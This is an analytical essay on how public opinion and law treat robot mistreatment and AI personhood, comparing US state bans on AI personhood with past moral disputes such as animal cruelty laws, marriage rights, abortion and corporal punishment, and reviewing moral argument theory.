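Someone who smashes another person's robot can face a charge such as vandalism or criminal damage. American states commonly grade the offence by the cost of the damage, so wrecking a $70,000 humanoid is a far more serious crime than wrecking a cheap toy robot that screams, even if onlookers find the toy's destruction more upsetting. Because the law protects the owner, a conviction is not evidence of whether the public thinks robots deserve protection.

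A law that stopped owners from abusing their own robots would be much better evidence. Modern animal cruelty laws restrict owners this way, though some early ones banned only the abuse of other people's animals. Even so, legislators might pass such a robot law to protect onlookers or discourage violence rather than to protect the robot.

### State laws against AI personhood

Recent American legislation has been about legal status instead. A legal person can hold rights and duties, as a company does when it owns property or signs a contract. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states had introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI this status or to declare that it is not conscious. By September 2026, four states had enacted bans on AI personhood. A fifth ban passed one chamber in Oklahoma:

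| State and year | What the bill excludes from personhood | House vote | Senate vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI, animals, the environment, objects | 50–17 | 30–5 | Law |
| North Dakota, 2023 | AI, animals, the environment, objects | 85–5 | 47–0 | Law |
| Utah, 2024 | AI, animals, plants, water, land and more | 58–11 | 19–6 | Law |
| Tennessee, 2026 | AI, software, hardware, machines | 93–2 | 26–6 | Law |
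| Oklahoma, 2026 | AI | 94–2 | None | Stalled |

The two oldest sets of votes come from Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) and LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026) gives the votes in both Tennessee chambers, and the legislative tracker FastDemocracy records that the bill became Public Chapter 781 on April 28. PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026) shows that Oklahoma's bill cleared a Senate committee in April, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it went no further. Its sponsor may bring back some of his ideas.

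These majorities are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because AI was largely incidental in the first three states. When Representative Tammy Nichols introduced the proposal in Idaho, she warned that organisations were seeking personhood for non-human entities to limit access to natural resources, according to the Associated Press's *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* (2022).

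The opposition in Utah was about nature as well. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* describes a Senate vote along party lines, after campaigners had argued that personhood might help get water to the Great Salt Lake. An animal-rights group then sued the state. Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026. The vote and the lawsuit show a real dispute over lakes and animals, so the party-line vote is not evidence that robots are a partisan issue.

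The Tennessee and Oklahoma votes are more relevant because those bills covered only machines. Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats in Tennessee's House, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for the ban. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democrat proposed a similar law in Kentucky in September 2026. Denying personhood to AI has support in both parties. Even in North Dakota, where the bill also covered animals and the environment, House Democrats backed it by seven to five, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023).

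Tennessee's House was less divided over legal rights for AIs than the public is. Two of the 95 members who voted (about 2%) opposed the ban, while 31% of respondents in the 2026 AIMS wave favoured legal rights for sentient AIs. The comparison is rough because the law doesn't assume that the AIs are sentient.

A legislator who votes for a law like this also gives up about as little as a survey respondent who ticks "agree". AI systems had no legal rights to lose, so AI Frontiers expects the laws to have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognising AI as a person.

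Similar laws in several states also can't count as independent evidence of agreement if legislators copied them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) notes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri took their definitions and their list of 11 excluded categories from Utah's law. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, whose authors oppose the bills, also found evidence of coordination between states and found almost no organised opposition. The lack of opposition could mean that people agree with the bills or that few have noticed them.

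Sponsors' reasons rarely have much to do with how people treat machines. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robots running companies, chatbots standing for election and deaths linked to AI companions. Signal Ohio reports that Ohio's House Bill 469 would make developers responsible for harm their systems cause. The only witness listed as an opponent in the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* (2025) came from TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. That suggests the dispute is more about who pays for accidents than about what people owe to machines.

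A legislator can, without contradiction, deny that robots are persons and still want to ban cruelty to them. North Dakota excludes both animals and AI from its definition of a person, yet it punishes cruelty to animals. A vote against personhood is therefore weak evidence of a legislator's views on mistreating robots.

Declaring that AI can't be sentient would be more relevant to the question, because cruelty laws usually exist to protect things that can suffer. The Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", and bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contain similar declarations. Missouri's bill passed a committee nine to none in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). None of the three had become law by September.

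## What past changes in moral opinion show

The AIMS record covers only five years, and moral opinion can take decades to settle, if it settles at all. Older disputes give some idea of how opinion changes over longer periods, but they have followed different paths. Americans came to agree about interracial marriage, are still divided over abortion after fifty years of polling, and have recently become less united about same-sex marriage. A researcher's expectations about attitudes toward robots will therefore depend heavily on which dispute she uses as a comparison.

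### Cruelty to animals in Britain

In 1772 James Granger, a clergyman in Oxfordshire, preached against cruelty to animals. He reported that the sermon disgusted almost everyone in two congregations, and that people took his mention of dogs and horses as a sign he was going mad. Bills against bull-baiting failed in Parliament in 1800 and 1802, as did a broader cruelty bill from Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, in 1809. Richard Martin, an Irish MP, got a bill through the House of Commons in 1821, but it failed in the Lords. Members laughed so much at a proposal to protect donkeys that a newspaper reporter couldn't hear the speech.

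Martin succeeded in 1822. According to PoliticsHome (2024), the bill passed its second reading, the main vote on its principle, by 29 votes to 18. The Commons had 658 members, so fewer than one in ten voted. UK Parliament's *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* made it an offence to "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, donkey, cow or sheep, with a fine of ten shillings to five pounds. The offence applied to owners too, although many Englishmen thought a man's right to beat his own horse was part of his liberty.

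Martin's Act of 1822 did not cover dogs, and bull-baiting continued for some years (Kean, 2022, *Martin's Act agreed July 1822*). The UK Parliament's *Cruelty to Animals Act* of 1835 set penalties for people who kept places for animal baiting and fighting.

Reformers argued that cruelty damaged people's character as well as hurting animals. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in the 1780s that what mattered about animals was whether they could suffer. But when campaigners founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824, the chairman of the first meeting said that one of its main aims was to improve the moral feelings of the lower classes. The 1835 Act stated both concerns, that impounded animals went without food for days and that fighting pits corrupted the people who visited them.

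Erskine's chief opponent, William Windham, did not deny that animals feel pain. He asked whom the courts should punish when a hired man beats somebody else's horse to please a passenger. He also complained that the bill would punish poor cattle drivers while leaving the sports of the rich alone.

The sequence shows that a legislature can restrict what owners do to their property while many people still find the idea ridiculous. It doesn't show how many people agreed with the Acts, because nobody polled the British public, and a vote of 29 to 18 is not evidence of a consensus.

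### Interracial and same-sex marriage

The table shows polling on the American marriage disputes, using figures from Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) and *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The last column counts everyone who did not approve as an opponent.

| Question | Year | Approve | Chance that two people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
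| Marriage between Black and white people | 1958 | 4% | 8% |
| | 1968 | 20% | 32% |
| | 1997 | 64% | 46% |
| | 2013 | 87% | 23% |
| | 2021 | 94% | 11% |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 1996 | 27% | 39% |
| | 2022 | 71% | 41% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 46% |

In 1958, the consensus among Americans was against interracial marriage. Opinion was then divided for decades before a consensus formed in favor of it. Measurements of the spread of opinion between 1958 and 1997 would have correctly shown the public growing steadily more divided, but that division was temporary.

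The gaps between groups also narrowed. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults and 17% of white adults approved, a gap of 39 points that had shrunk to three by 2021. Approval among adults aged 50 and over rose from 27% in 1991 to 91% in 2021, seven points below the figure for people under 30.

Cohort replacement can't explain all of that. Everyone who was at least 50 in 2021 was at least 20 in 1991, when approval was no higher than 64% in any age group. Even if they had all come from the most approving group, their approval would still have had to rise by 27 points. Immigration and differences in death rates could account for a little of this, but many people must have changed their minds.

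The law on interracial marriage changed well before public opinion did. The Supreme Court struck down bans in 1967, and a year later only one American in five approved of such marriages.

Support for same-sex marriage rose faster, by 44 points in 26 years, reaching 71% in 2022. It stayed there in 2023 but had slipped to 65% by May 2026. Most of the drop came from Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, while Democrats stayed at 87%. The gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 50. Gallup (2025) had already called the previous year's gap of 47 points the largest since it began asking in 1996.

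Moral judgements of gay and lesbian relations followed a similar course. The share of Americans who found them acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in 2023. It has stayed close to that level since, and was 62% in 2026.

American support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of the public in 1996 to about two thirds now. Two randomly chosen Americans are slightly more likely to disagree about it now than in 1996, because two thirds is closer to an even split than a quarter. Under the working rule, the question still counts as contested, although people often cite it as the model of a moral question that the public has settled.

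### Fifty years of division over abortion

In 1975, 21% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in any circumstances, 54% only in certain circumstances and 22% in none. In 2026 the figures were 33%, 48% and 17%, according to Gallup (2026). The middle answer has been the most popular in every poll in the series, with between 48% and 61%.

That looks like a stable compromise until Gallup asks the people in the middle what they mean. In 2026, about a third of them wanted abortion to be legal in most circumstances and two thirds in only a few. Adding the people at the two ends gives 48% for broad legality and 49% against it, as Hogenboom-Jones (2026), in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, reports. (Pew found 63% in favour in 2024, but it offered "illegal in most cases" where Gallup offers "legal in only a few circumstances". The two phrases describe much the same policy, and the first is probably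 harder to choose.)

Opinion on abortion has moved back and forth around an even split. The share who find it morally acceptable was 36% in 2009, reached 54% in 2024 and was 49% in 2026. The parties are also further apart on abortion than on same-sex marriage, with 73% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans calling abortion acceptable.

### Hitting children

Unlike the other American cases, physical punishment of children resembles robot mistreatment in that much of it happens at home and the person doing it usually has authority over the child. Approval has fallen in several countries, though mostly over decades.

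In 1957 Sweden removed the legal defence for parents who hit their children, and in 1979 it banned the practice outright. Durrant's *Findings of International Research on Law Reform* charts the share of Swedish adults who approve of it falling from 53% in 1965 to 26% in 1981 and 8% in 2011. Surveys missing from the chart show that approval was already down to 35% by 1971, so two thirds of the drop between 1965 and 1981 had happened eight years before the ban. Without those surveys, the chart can easily give the impression that the ban caused that drop.

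Roberts (2000), in *Changing public attitudes towards corporal punishment*, analysed the Swedish polls and concluded that the ban did not speed the decline in support. He thinks changing opinion may have produced the law.

New Zealand banned physical punishment in 2007, when opinion was much less favourable to a ban. According to Durrant, 87% of adults thought physical punishment was sometimes all right in 1993, 52% in 1998 and 58% in 2008, just after the ban. Campaigners then forced a referendum on whether "a smack as part of good parental correction" should be a criminal offence. The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Final result of the citizens initiated referendum* (2009) reports that 87.4% of votes were "No", on a turnout of 56%.

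The referendum result is much more lopsided than the survey result, partly because their questions were different. Someone can think that smacking is wrong without wanting to prosecute a parent for it. The phrase "good parental correction" probably also helped the "No" side, and people who disliked the ban had more reason to vote.

Approval in New Zealand had fallen to 40% by 2013, a drop of 18 points in five years. The drop came after the ban, so it fits less well with Roberts's view that law has no effect on opinion, but it doesn't prove that law affects opinion. Approval had fallen by 35 points between 1993 and 1998 without any ban.

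Durrant also presents a 2007 comparison of 1,000 parents in each of five countries. In Sweden and Germany, which had both a ban and a public education campaign, 9% reported using physical punishment. The figure was 14% in Austria, which had only a ban, 50% in Spain, which had only a campaign, and 92% in France, which had neither. But Austria, Spain and France also differ in many other ways, and parents have a reason to hide physical punishment where it is illegal. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a correlation between bans and low reported use than of causation in either direction.

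In the United States, 83% of adults agreed in 1986 that a "good, hard spanking" is sometimes necessary. Press Herald reports that agreement then levelled off at 68% to 72% in the decade to 2014. The latest figure in Salem Interactive Media's *As views on spanking shift worldwide, most US adults support it* is 56%. More than a third of states still let teachers paddle or spank students, according to Erickson (2025).

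*Which Americans support spanking kids?* (Deseret News, 2021) describes a different survey, in which nearly 68% of conservatives thought spanking might be needed and nearly 62% of liberals thought it was not, an ideological gap of about 30 points. Someone who had studied only the decade of level figures would have wrongly concluded that American opinion had settled.

Opinion in Britain appears to have moved further. The market-research archive AMSR cites a 1990 poll in which 86% of parents said a ban on physical punishment at home would be a bad thing. In 2024, 52% of adults in England supported such a ban. The polls differed in wording and in the groups sampled, so the size of the change is uncertain, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

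### Parties that sort and parties that follow

Same-sex marriage and abortion both now divide the American parties, but the two divisions developed differently. In *Was There a Culture War?*, Baldassarri and Park (2020) compared how party opinion changed on 78 issues, 37 of them moral. They included every issue that the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, had asked about at least three times between 1972 and 2016, and added moral questions from the General Social Survey. For each issue, they calculated the share of Democrats and of Republicans who gave a liberal answer, and then fitted trends to each type of issue.

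On economic and civil rights issues, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative, while national opinion hardly changed. In both 1972 and 2016, about 32% of Americans thought the government should make sure everyone has a job and a good standard of living. But between 1972 and 2012, support rose from 39% to 47% among Democrats and fell from 20% to 13% among Republicans.

On most moral issues, both parties became more liberal, and Democrats did so first. In the late 1980s, about half of each party supported laws against firing people for being gay. Democratic support grew through the 1990s while Republican support did not change, which opened a wide gap. Republicans then began to catch up, and by 2012 four fifths of the public supported such laws and the gap had almost closed. Younger generations replacing older ones cannot explain changes this fast.

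A gap that opens and then closes is what one would expect when two groups adopt the same view at different times. Suppose that a new view spreads through each party along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, and that Republicans are ten years behind:

| Year | Democrats who hold the view | Republicans who hold it | Public | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 2% | 7% | 10 points |
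| 20 | 50% | 12% | 31% | 38 points |
| 25 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 46 points |
| 30 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 38 points |
| 40 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 10 points |

A researcher with data for only the first 25 years would see the gap more than quadruple and might well report that the parties were polarising. She could avoid this mistake by looking at each party separately, because Republican support rises throughout, whereas it would fall if the parties were sorting.

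High overall agreement also limits the gap between the parties. If the two parties are equal in size and 80% of the public holds a view, the parties can't be more than 40 points apart.

Abortion was the main exception. Support for legal abortion grew in both parties in the 1970s, but in the late 1980s Republicans turned more conservative on the issue while Democrats kept becoming more liberal. Baldassarri and Park borrow the term "arrested development" to mean that the issue was following the usual moral pattern until it became political.

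Same-sex marriage may now be a second exception. Baldassarri and Park's data end in 2016, when Republican support was still growing. They expected Republicans to catch up eventually on many issues, though they acknowledged that some gaps might never close completely. But Republican support for same-sex marriage later reversed, falling 18 points. The pattern Baldassarri and Park found describes 1972 to 2016 well, but it would be unwise to assume that it always holds.

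In the AIMS results, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen. If the parties had sorted evenly, with Democrats gaining sympathy as fast as Republicans lost it, the national figures would not have changed. Either both parties lost sympathy, perhaps at different speeds, or one lost more than the other gained. The share of each party that agreed in each wave would show which.

### How to choose a comparison without knowing the answer

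Writers who compare robots with earlier victims of mistreatment tend to pick reforms that succeeded, such as the abolition of slavery. Using only successful reforms will always make a similar change for robots look likely. Successes alone also can't show which features help a reform succeed, because failed reforms may have had the same features.

Imagine 100 campaigns to protect some group, of which 30 succeed. Most people knew some of the victims personally in 24 of the 30 successes and 56 of the 70 failures, which is 80% of each. Campaigns with this feature succeeded 30% of the time (24 out of 80), and so did campaigns without it (6 out of 20), so personal acquaintance made no difference. Someone who looked only at the successes might wrongly conclude that it was the key.

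The remedy is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Baldassarri and Park offer a good model. They included every issue that had appeared in a survey at least three times, which brought in guaranteed jobs and spanking along with gay rights, regardless of which way opinion had moved.

Gallup's list of moral practices could serve the same purpose. At least three quarters of the public took the same side on only four of the 20 practices on the 2026 list: birth control, polygamy, human cloning and extramarital affairs. On 14 of the other 16, the smaller side had at least 27%. Contested questions are therefore more common than agreed ones on this list, but it probably overstates division, since there is little point in polling people about something that nobody defends.

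Moral opinion can also reverse. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that acceptance of birth control fell from 92% in 2022 to 83% in 2026, and acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58%. A researcher who chose these examples in 2022 could easily have assumed that the long rise in acceptance was permanent.

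Once she has a list of cases, the researcher needs to score each of them on features that could plausibly affect how opinion moves. Four seem especially relevant to robots:

- Whether the victim can speak for itself. A couple who can't marry can explain why that hurts them, but a horse can't.
- Whether people know victims personally. Baldassarri and Park suggest that Republicans accepted gay rights quickly partly because they were about as likely as Democrats to have a gay relative or close friend. They offer this as speculation.
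- How much the reform would cost other people.
- Whether people dispute that the victim suffers any harm.

The scores should describe the features as they were at the start of a dispute, because reforms often change them. For example, more gay people came out to their families as acceptance grew. The researcher also has to decide who the victim is. If the reform is protection, the robot's counterpart in the abortion dispute is the fetus, as opponents of abortion see it. A study of the movement to legalise abortion would score women instead and get very different results.

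Here is one possible set of scores, where 0 means no or very little, 1 means partly and 2 means yes or a lot:

| Case | Victim can speak | People know victims | Cost to others | Harm disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating animals, Britain, 1820s | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interracial marriage, US, 1958 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same-sex marriage, US, 1996 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abortion, US, 1975 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
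| Hitting children, US, 1986 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kicking one's own humanoid robot, US, 2026 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The robot scores 1 for speech because it can plead with its owner, but the owner may doubt that the words express anything. Each case's distance from the robot is the sum of the differences between their scores. Interracial marriage and abortion are closest at 3, same-sex marriage and hitting children are at 4, and beating animals is furthest at 6.

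Opinion became nearly unanimous in one of the two closest cases and stayed divided in the other, so these scores can't predict what will happen to opinion about robots. The ranking also depends on which features the researcher scores. If the researcher adds whether the victim is non-human and whether somebody owns it, robots and animals score 2 on both and the human cases score 0. Each human case then moves four points further from robots, to 7 or 8, while animals stay at 6 and go from the least similar case to the most similar.

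The comparison also depends on which act is being judged. Deleting a chatbot would score 2 for cost, because companies and users routinely replace old software, and 1 for acquaintance, because many people talk to chatbots. On the original four features, abortion would then be the closest case, at a distance of 2, and interracial marriage the furthest, at 6.

A feature belongs on the list only if it helps predict how opinion changes. Robots, like animals, are property, but that matters only if disputes over owned victims tend to develop differently from other disputes. Five cases are far too few to test this. A researcher could instead score all 37 of Baldassarri and Park's moral issues on each feature, find which features predict change in half of the issues, and check whether they also predict change in the other half.

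Two people should do the scoring separately, without seeing the later polls. Most people know how the famous disputes ended, so it would help if the scorers worked from arguments made at the time. Someone who reads only the 1821 debate, with its laughter about donkeys, may judge the prospects of animal protection differently from someone who remembers that the reformers won. Theories of why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others can suggest further features to test.

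### Is animal cruelty the closest case?

Even so, animals are the most popular comparison, and the acts are much more alike than in any of the marriage disputes. A man who kicks his robot dog does to it what the 1822 Act forbade owners to do to their horses. In both cases, the law starts by treating the victim as the owner's property, and critics find the idea of protecting it comical. Selinger's *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots* describes Kate Darling's proposal to give social robots some legal protection because people become attached to them so easily.

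The argument from character also applies easily to robots, since it doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. If it helped to pass the British laws, doubts about robot sentience need not prevent similar laws for robots.

Sentience may also never have mattered to people as much as they suppose. BBC Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it* cites the psychologist Hal Herzog, who argues that our concern for animals depends more on fluffy ears and big eyes than on their capacity for pain. People love dogs, for example, but eat pigs. On this view, people will protect the robots that appeal to them. Ladak and colleagues found that a human-like body makes people less willing to harm a machine, which is consistent with this view.

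Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio reject the comparison between robots and animals. Their *Why robots should not be treated like animals* (2018) grants that people can train both and grow attached to both. But according to the University of Bergen's summary of the argument, they think the analogy leaves out the most important difference, which is that animals suffer and robots do not.

By 1822 most people accepted that a beaten horse feels pain, so British reformers had to persuade them that the pain mattered. Even Windham, who opposed the reformers, argued about enforcement and fairness instead of denying that animals feel pain. Campaigners for robots would first have to persuade people that robots can feel pain, since only about 17% of Americans think that any current AI is sentient.

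Not everyone in the past believed that animals feel pain. The seventeenth-century philosopher Nicolas Malebranche held that animals can't suffer, and people still disagree about fish and invertebrates, as Slate's *The Challenge of Determining Whether an A.I. Is Sentient* (2016) recounts. Scientists do have some agreed signs to look for in animals, such as a nervous system and a change in behaviour after a painkiller, but these signs are hard to apply to a machine.

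Opinion about machines is also less firm than the 17% suggests. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, cited in *AI and Consciousness* (2026), most US participants saw at least some possibility that large language models are conscious. Many people may therefore be unsure whether machines feel anything, which leaves more room for opinion to move in either direction.

But disagreement about sentience can't be the only difference. When Martínez and Winter told people to assume that AI could feel pleasure and pain, respondents still wanted the law to protect it much less than animals. Some may not have accepted the assumption, but if the rest did, evidence of robot sentience would narrow the gap in support for legal protection between robots and animals without closing it.

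A researcher who chooses animals as the comparison for robots still has to decide which dispute about animals to use. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) notes that people who make this comparison usually have pets and working animals in mind, while our treatment of animals in general is inconsistent. Almost everyone in the United States favours some protection of animals from harm and exploitation. But in Gallup's 2026 poll, 57% found wearing fur acceptable and 38% found it wrong, and for medical testing on animals the figures were 45% and 48%.

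Kicking a robot for fun resembles beating a horse. Deleting a robot to make room for a newer model is more like killing an animal because it is useful, and people still disagree about that two centuries after Martin's Act. The animal comparison therefore gives some reason to expect that people will agree about gratuitous violence against robots long before they agree about deletion, if they ever agree on either.

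Researchers can also compare attitudes toward animals and AIs directly. The Sentience Institute has run a separate survey on animals since 2017. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) makes public the answers of 7,165 people across six waves. The survey overlaps with AIMS in 2021, 2023 and 2025. If concern for animals also fell over those years, the fall in sympathy for AIs may be part of a wider change in how Americans feel about non-humans. If it held steady, the cause is more likely to be specific to AI.

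## Why people object, and what their reasons predict

People who condemn robot abuse usually do so because they think that the robot may suffer, that the act shows or forms a bad character, that the abuser may go on to hurt people or animals, or that the act wastes something valuable. These reasons depend on different facts. For example, proof that machines feel nothing would end the worry about suffering but not the one about character. Predicting how opinion will change therefore requires knowing why people object as well as how many do.

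### Four objections and the case against them

Only the objection from suffering treats the robot as a moral patient. If it is right, it applies to owners and engineers as much as to strangers and pranksters. But it doesn't persuade people who are sure that a robot feels nothing, and some people who accept it apply it only to future machines. One participant in the 2026 study by Yang and colleagues wrote, "If they become sentient then yes, there should be laws".

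The objection from character is that abuse may reveal existing cruelty, which another participant called an "inner bully", or may make the abuser crueller. These are separate claims, and evidence for the first doesn't establish the second. Researchers reported in 2018 that people who verbally abuse robots are more antisocial in general, but that could be because antisocial people insult robots along with everything else.

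The worry that robot abuse will spread to people and animals usually rests on the second claim. Testing that claim would require randomly assigning people to abuse a robot or leave it alone, then observing how they treat others, probably for months.

The objection that mistreating a robot is wasteful is the least controversial, and the weakest against people who mistreat their own robots. Most people think an owner may throw away a working television, even if they consider it foolish.

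| Objection | An owner kicks his humanoid for fun | An engineer kicks it to test its balance | A user deletes an old chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot may suffer | Applies if it can feel | Applies if it can feel | Applies if it can feel and deletion harms it |
| Bad character | Applies | Doesn't apply | Rarely applies |
| People or animals may be next | Applies if habits carry over | Doesn't apply | Rarely applies |
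| Waste | Weak, because he owns it | Weak | Weak |

People can object to an owner kicking a robot without deciding whether robots feel anything, but objections to deleting an AI nearly always depend on the answer. This may partly explain why Americans in a 2025 survey disapproved of habitually insulting a voice assistant but accepted deleting an AI companion that asked to be spared.

People on the other side argue that a machine can't be wronged. On this view, an act wrongs something only if it goes against that thing's interests, and a machine that experiences nothing has none. "Sure, you can do whatever you want to it", one viewer wrote. Another thought robots should have the same protection as "a house, a guitar, a TV".

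They can also explain why so many people feel otherwise. A face or legs set off sympathy whether or not the robot can feel anything, much as a film can make people cry over a fictional character. One viewer judged the abuse acceptable but "still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain". If sympathy responds to a robot's shape, it is a poor guide to which machines matter morally, and a company could exploit it by giving its products sad eyes. Concern for machines may also take attention away from people and animals that certainly suffer.

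People who hold this view can also answer the objection from character by saying that a man who is certain his robot feels nothing is no more cruel than an actor who stabs a dummy. The usual reply is that the actor isn't enjoying the dummy's apparent pain, whereas some people seem to kick robots because the stumbling looks like distress. Even people who agree on everything about machines can disagree about whether it is bad to enjoy a convincing imitation of suffering.

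### What viewers of the three videos said

The 201 viewers in the study by Yang and colleagues reported about 1.1 points less anger over the spider-like robot than over the two-legged robot or the humanoid, with a margin of error of about 0.6. The researchers also measured how much weight participants gave to various moral values. They subtracted each person's score for loyalty, authority and purity from the score for harm and fairness, and called the result "progressivism". They then split the sample at the median, which was 1.63 points. Many people in the less progressive half therefore still cared more about harm and fairness than about the other values. The written answers differed by both robot and values:

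| | Spider-like robot | Two-legged or humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Less progressive | 33 people. Curious and detached; the robot is just a machine and belongs to its owner | 68 people. Uncomfortable; the abuse reflects badly on the abusers; about 40% for some legal protection and 60% against |
| More progressive | 37 people. Mostly detached, with some pity they considered irrational; property law is enough | 63 people. Angry and sad; the abusers have bad characters; protection may be right if robots become sentient or join the family |

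Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral concern to it, while their moral values shape how they reason about it. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. They found no significant interaction between type of robot and moral values. The only difference they report on the rating scales between the more and less progressive halves of the sample is that the more progressive half was more willing to be physically near the robot. The rest of the evidence comes from open answers, and they don't say how many people gave each reason. The 40% who favoured protection were about 27 people, and that percentage has a margin of error of roughly 12 points.

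The videos also showed different acts, which could have affected the reasons people gave. Viewers could take pulling off the spider's legs for an experiment, and one thought it was "probably a test". In the other two videos, people laughed as they kicked and pushed the robots. Laughter is direct evidence of character, so it may have prompted the remarks about bullies regardless of how the robots looked. Showing the same laughing people kicking all three robots would separate the effect of the robots' appearance from the effect of the people's behavior.

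Even so, people in both halves criticised the abusers' character when the robot was two-legged or humanoid, so this objection appeals to people with different moral values.

### How arguments could move a whole public

Moral argument theory is an attempt to predict which side of a moral question will gain support from the kinds of argument available to each. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out its four assumptions:

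1. People hear arguments about moral questions in conversation and in the media.
2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone. Arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People agree about which arguments support which side, even when they disagree about who is right.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when an argument is of a kind that matters to them.

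Evidence on the third assumption comes from *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021). Americans answered moral questions, ticked the arguments that supported their answers, and then ticked the arguments they thought someone with the opposite answer would choose. Liberals and conservatives largely agreed on which arguments went with which answers, as did people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil.

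The argument advantage of "yes" is the share of the four widely accepted kinds of argument that a participant thinks support "yes", minus the share they think support "no". For example, if a participant thinks that a harm and a fairness argument support "yes", while only a liberty argument supports "no", the advantage is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The advantage for the question is the average over all participants.

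Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* uses same-sex marriage as an example. Supporters appeal to fairness, which matters to almost everyone, while opponents appeal to authority and purity. Euthanasia has powerful arguments on both sides, so opinion on it changes more slowly.

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, model the process mathematically. Liberals make up a share *q* of the public. In each period, a person has a chance *d* of hearing an argument for somebody else's opinion. If that opinion differs from her own, the argument persuades her with probability *s*, unless she is a liberal who already holds the opinion with the advantage. In that case the probability is (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage.

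If *l* is the share of liberals and *p* the share of the whole public who hold the favoured opinion, the model's equations combine into a simple result:

change in *p* = *d* × *s* × *a* × *q* × *l* × (1 − *p*)

Switches in the two directions cancel out, except when a liberal who holds the favoured opinion hears an argument against it and resists. Suppose half the public is liberal, both groups are evenly split, *a* is 0.4 and *d* × *s* is 0.1 a year. In the first year, support rises by one point among liberals and not at all among conservatives, or half a point overall. Conservatives then start to follow because more of the people they talk to hold the favoured opinion.

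In the model, the gap between the groups therefore opens and later closes, as happened with American opinion on firing people for being gay. The model also predicts that everyone will eventually agree on any question where one side has an argument advantage, however small, although this could take centuries.

### How well the theory has predicted change

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, summarise a 2019 study of 74 moral issues over 44 years of American polling, which found that the argument advantage explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between this advantage and the trend in opinion across 35 policies, and the 2022 paper by Eriksson and colleagues reports 0.61 across 27 issues in American election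 surveys. Squaring these correlations shows that the advantage explains about 62% and 37% of the variation.

In the widest test, Strimling and colleagues (2025) covered 33 issues in 94 societies. They asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate how well each argument applied to each side of an issue, then compared each side's resulting advantage with decades of international surveys. In their preregistered analyses, the correlation was 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for 15 issues in another. Across all 33 issues it was 0.63, which corresponds to about 40% of the variation.

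Their figures for individual issues show where the theory works:

| Argument advantage of either side | Issues | Opinion moved toward that side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | 16 | 13 |
| 0.2 to 0.29 | 3 | 2 |
| Less than 0.2 | 14 | 4 |

The advantage predicts the direction of change well when it is large but is useless when it is small. The effect is also slow. Across the 33 issues, each extra 0.1 of advantage is associated with a shift of just over one percentage point in ten years for an evenly split public.

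Strimling and colleagues discuss one issue on which the theory's prediction failed, immigrant rights. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, with an advantage of 0.47, but support has fallen. They suggest this happened because migration increased and people began to worry about its consequences. The theory leaves out such changes because it treats the arguments as fixed.

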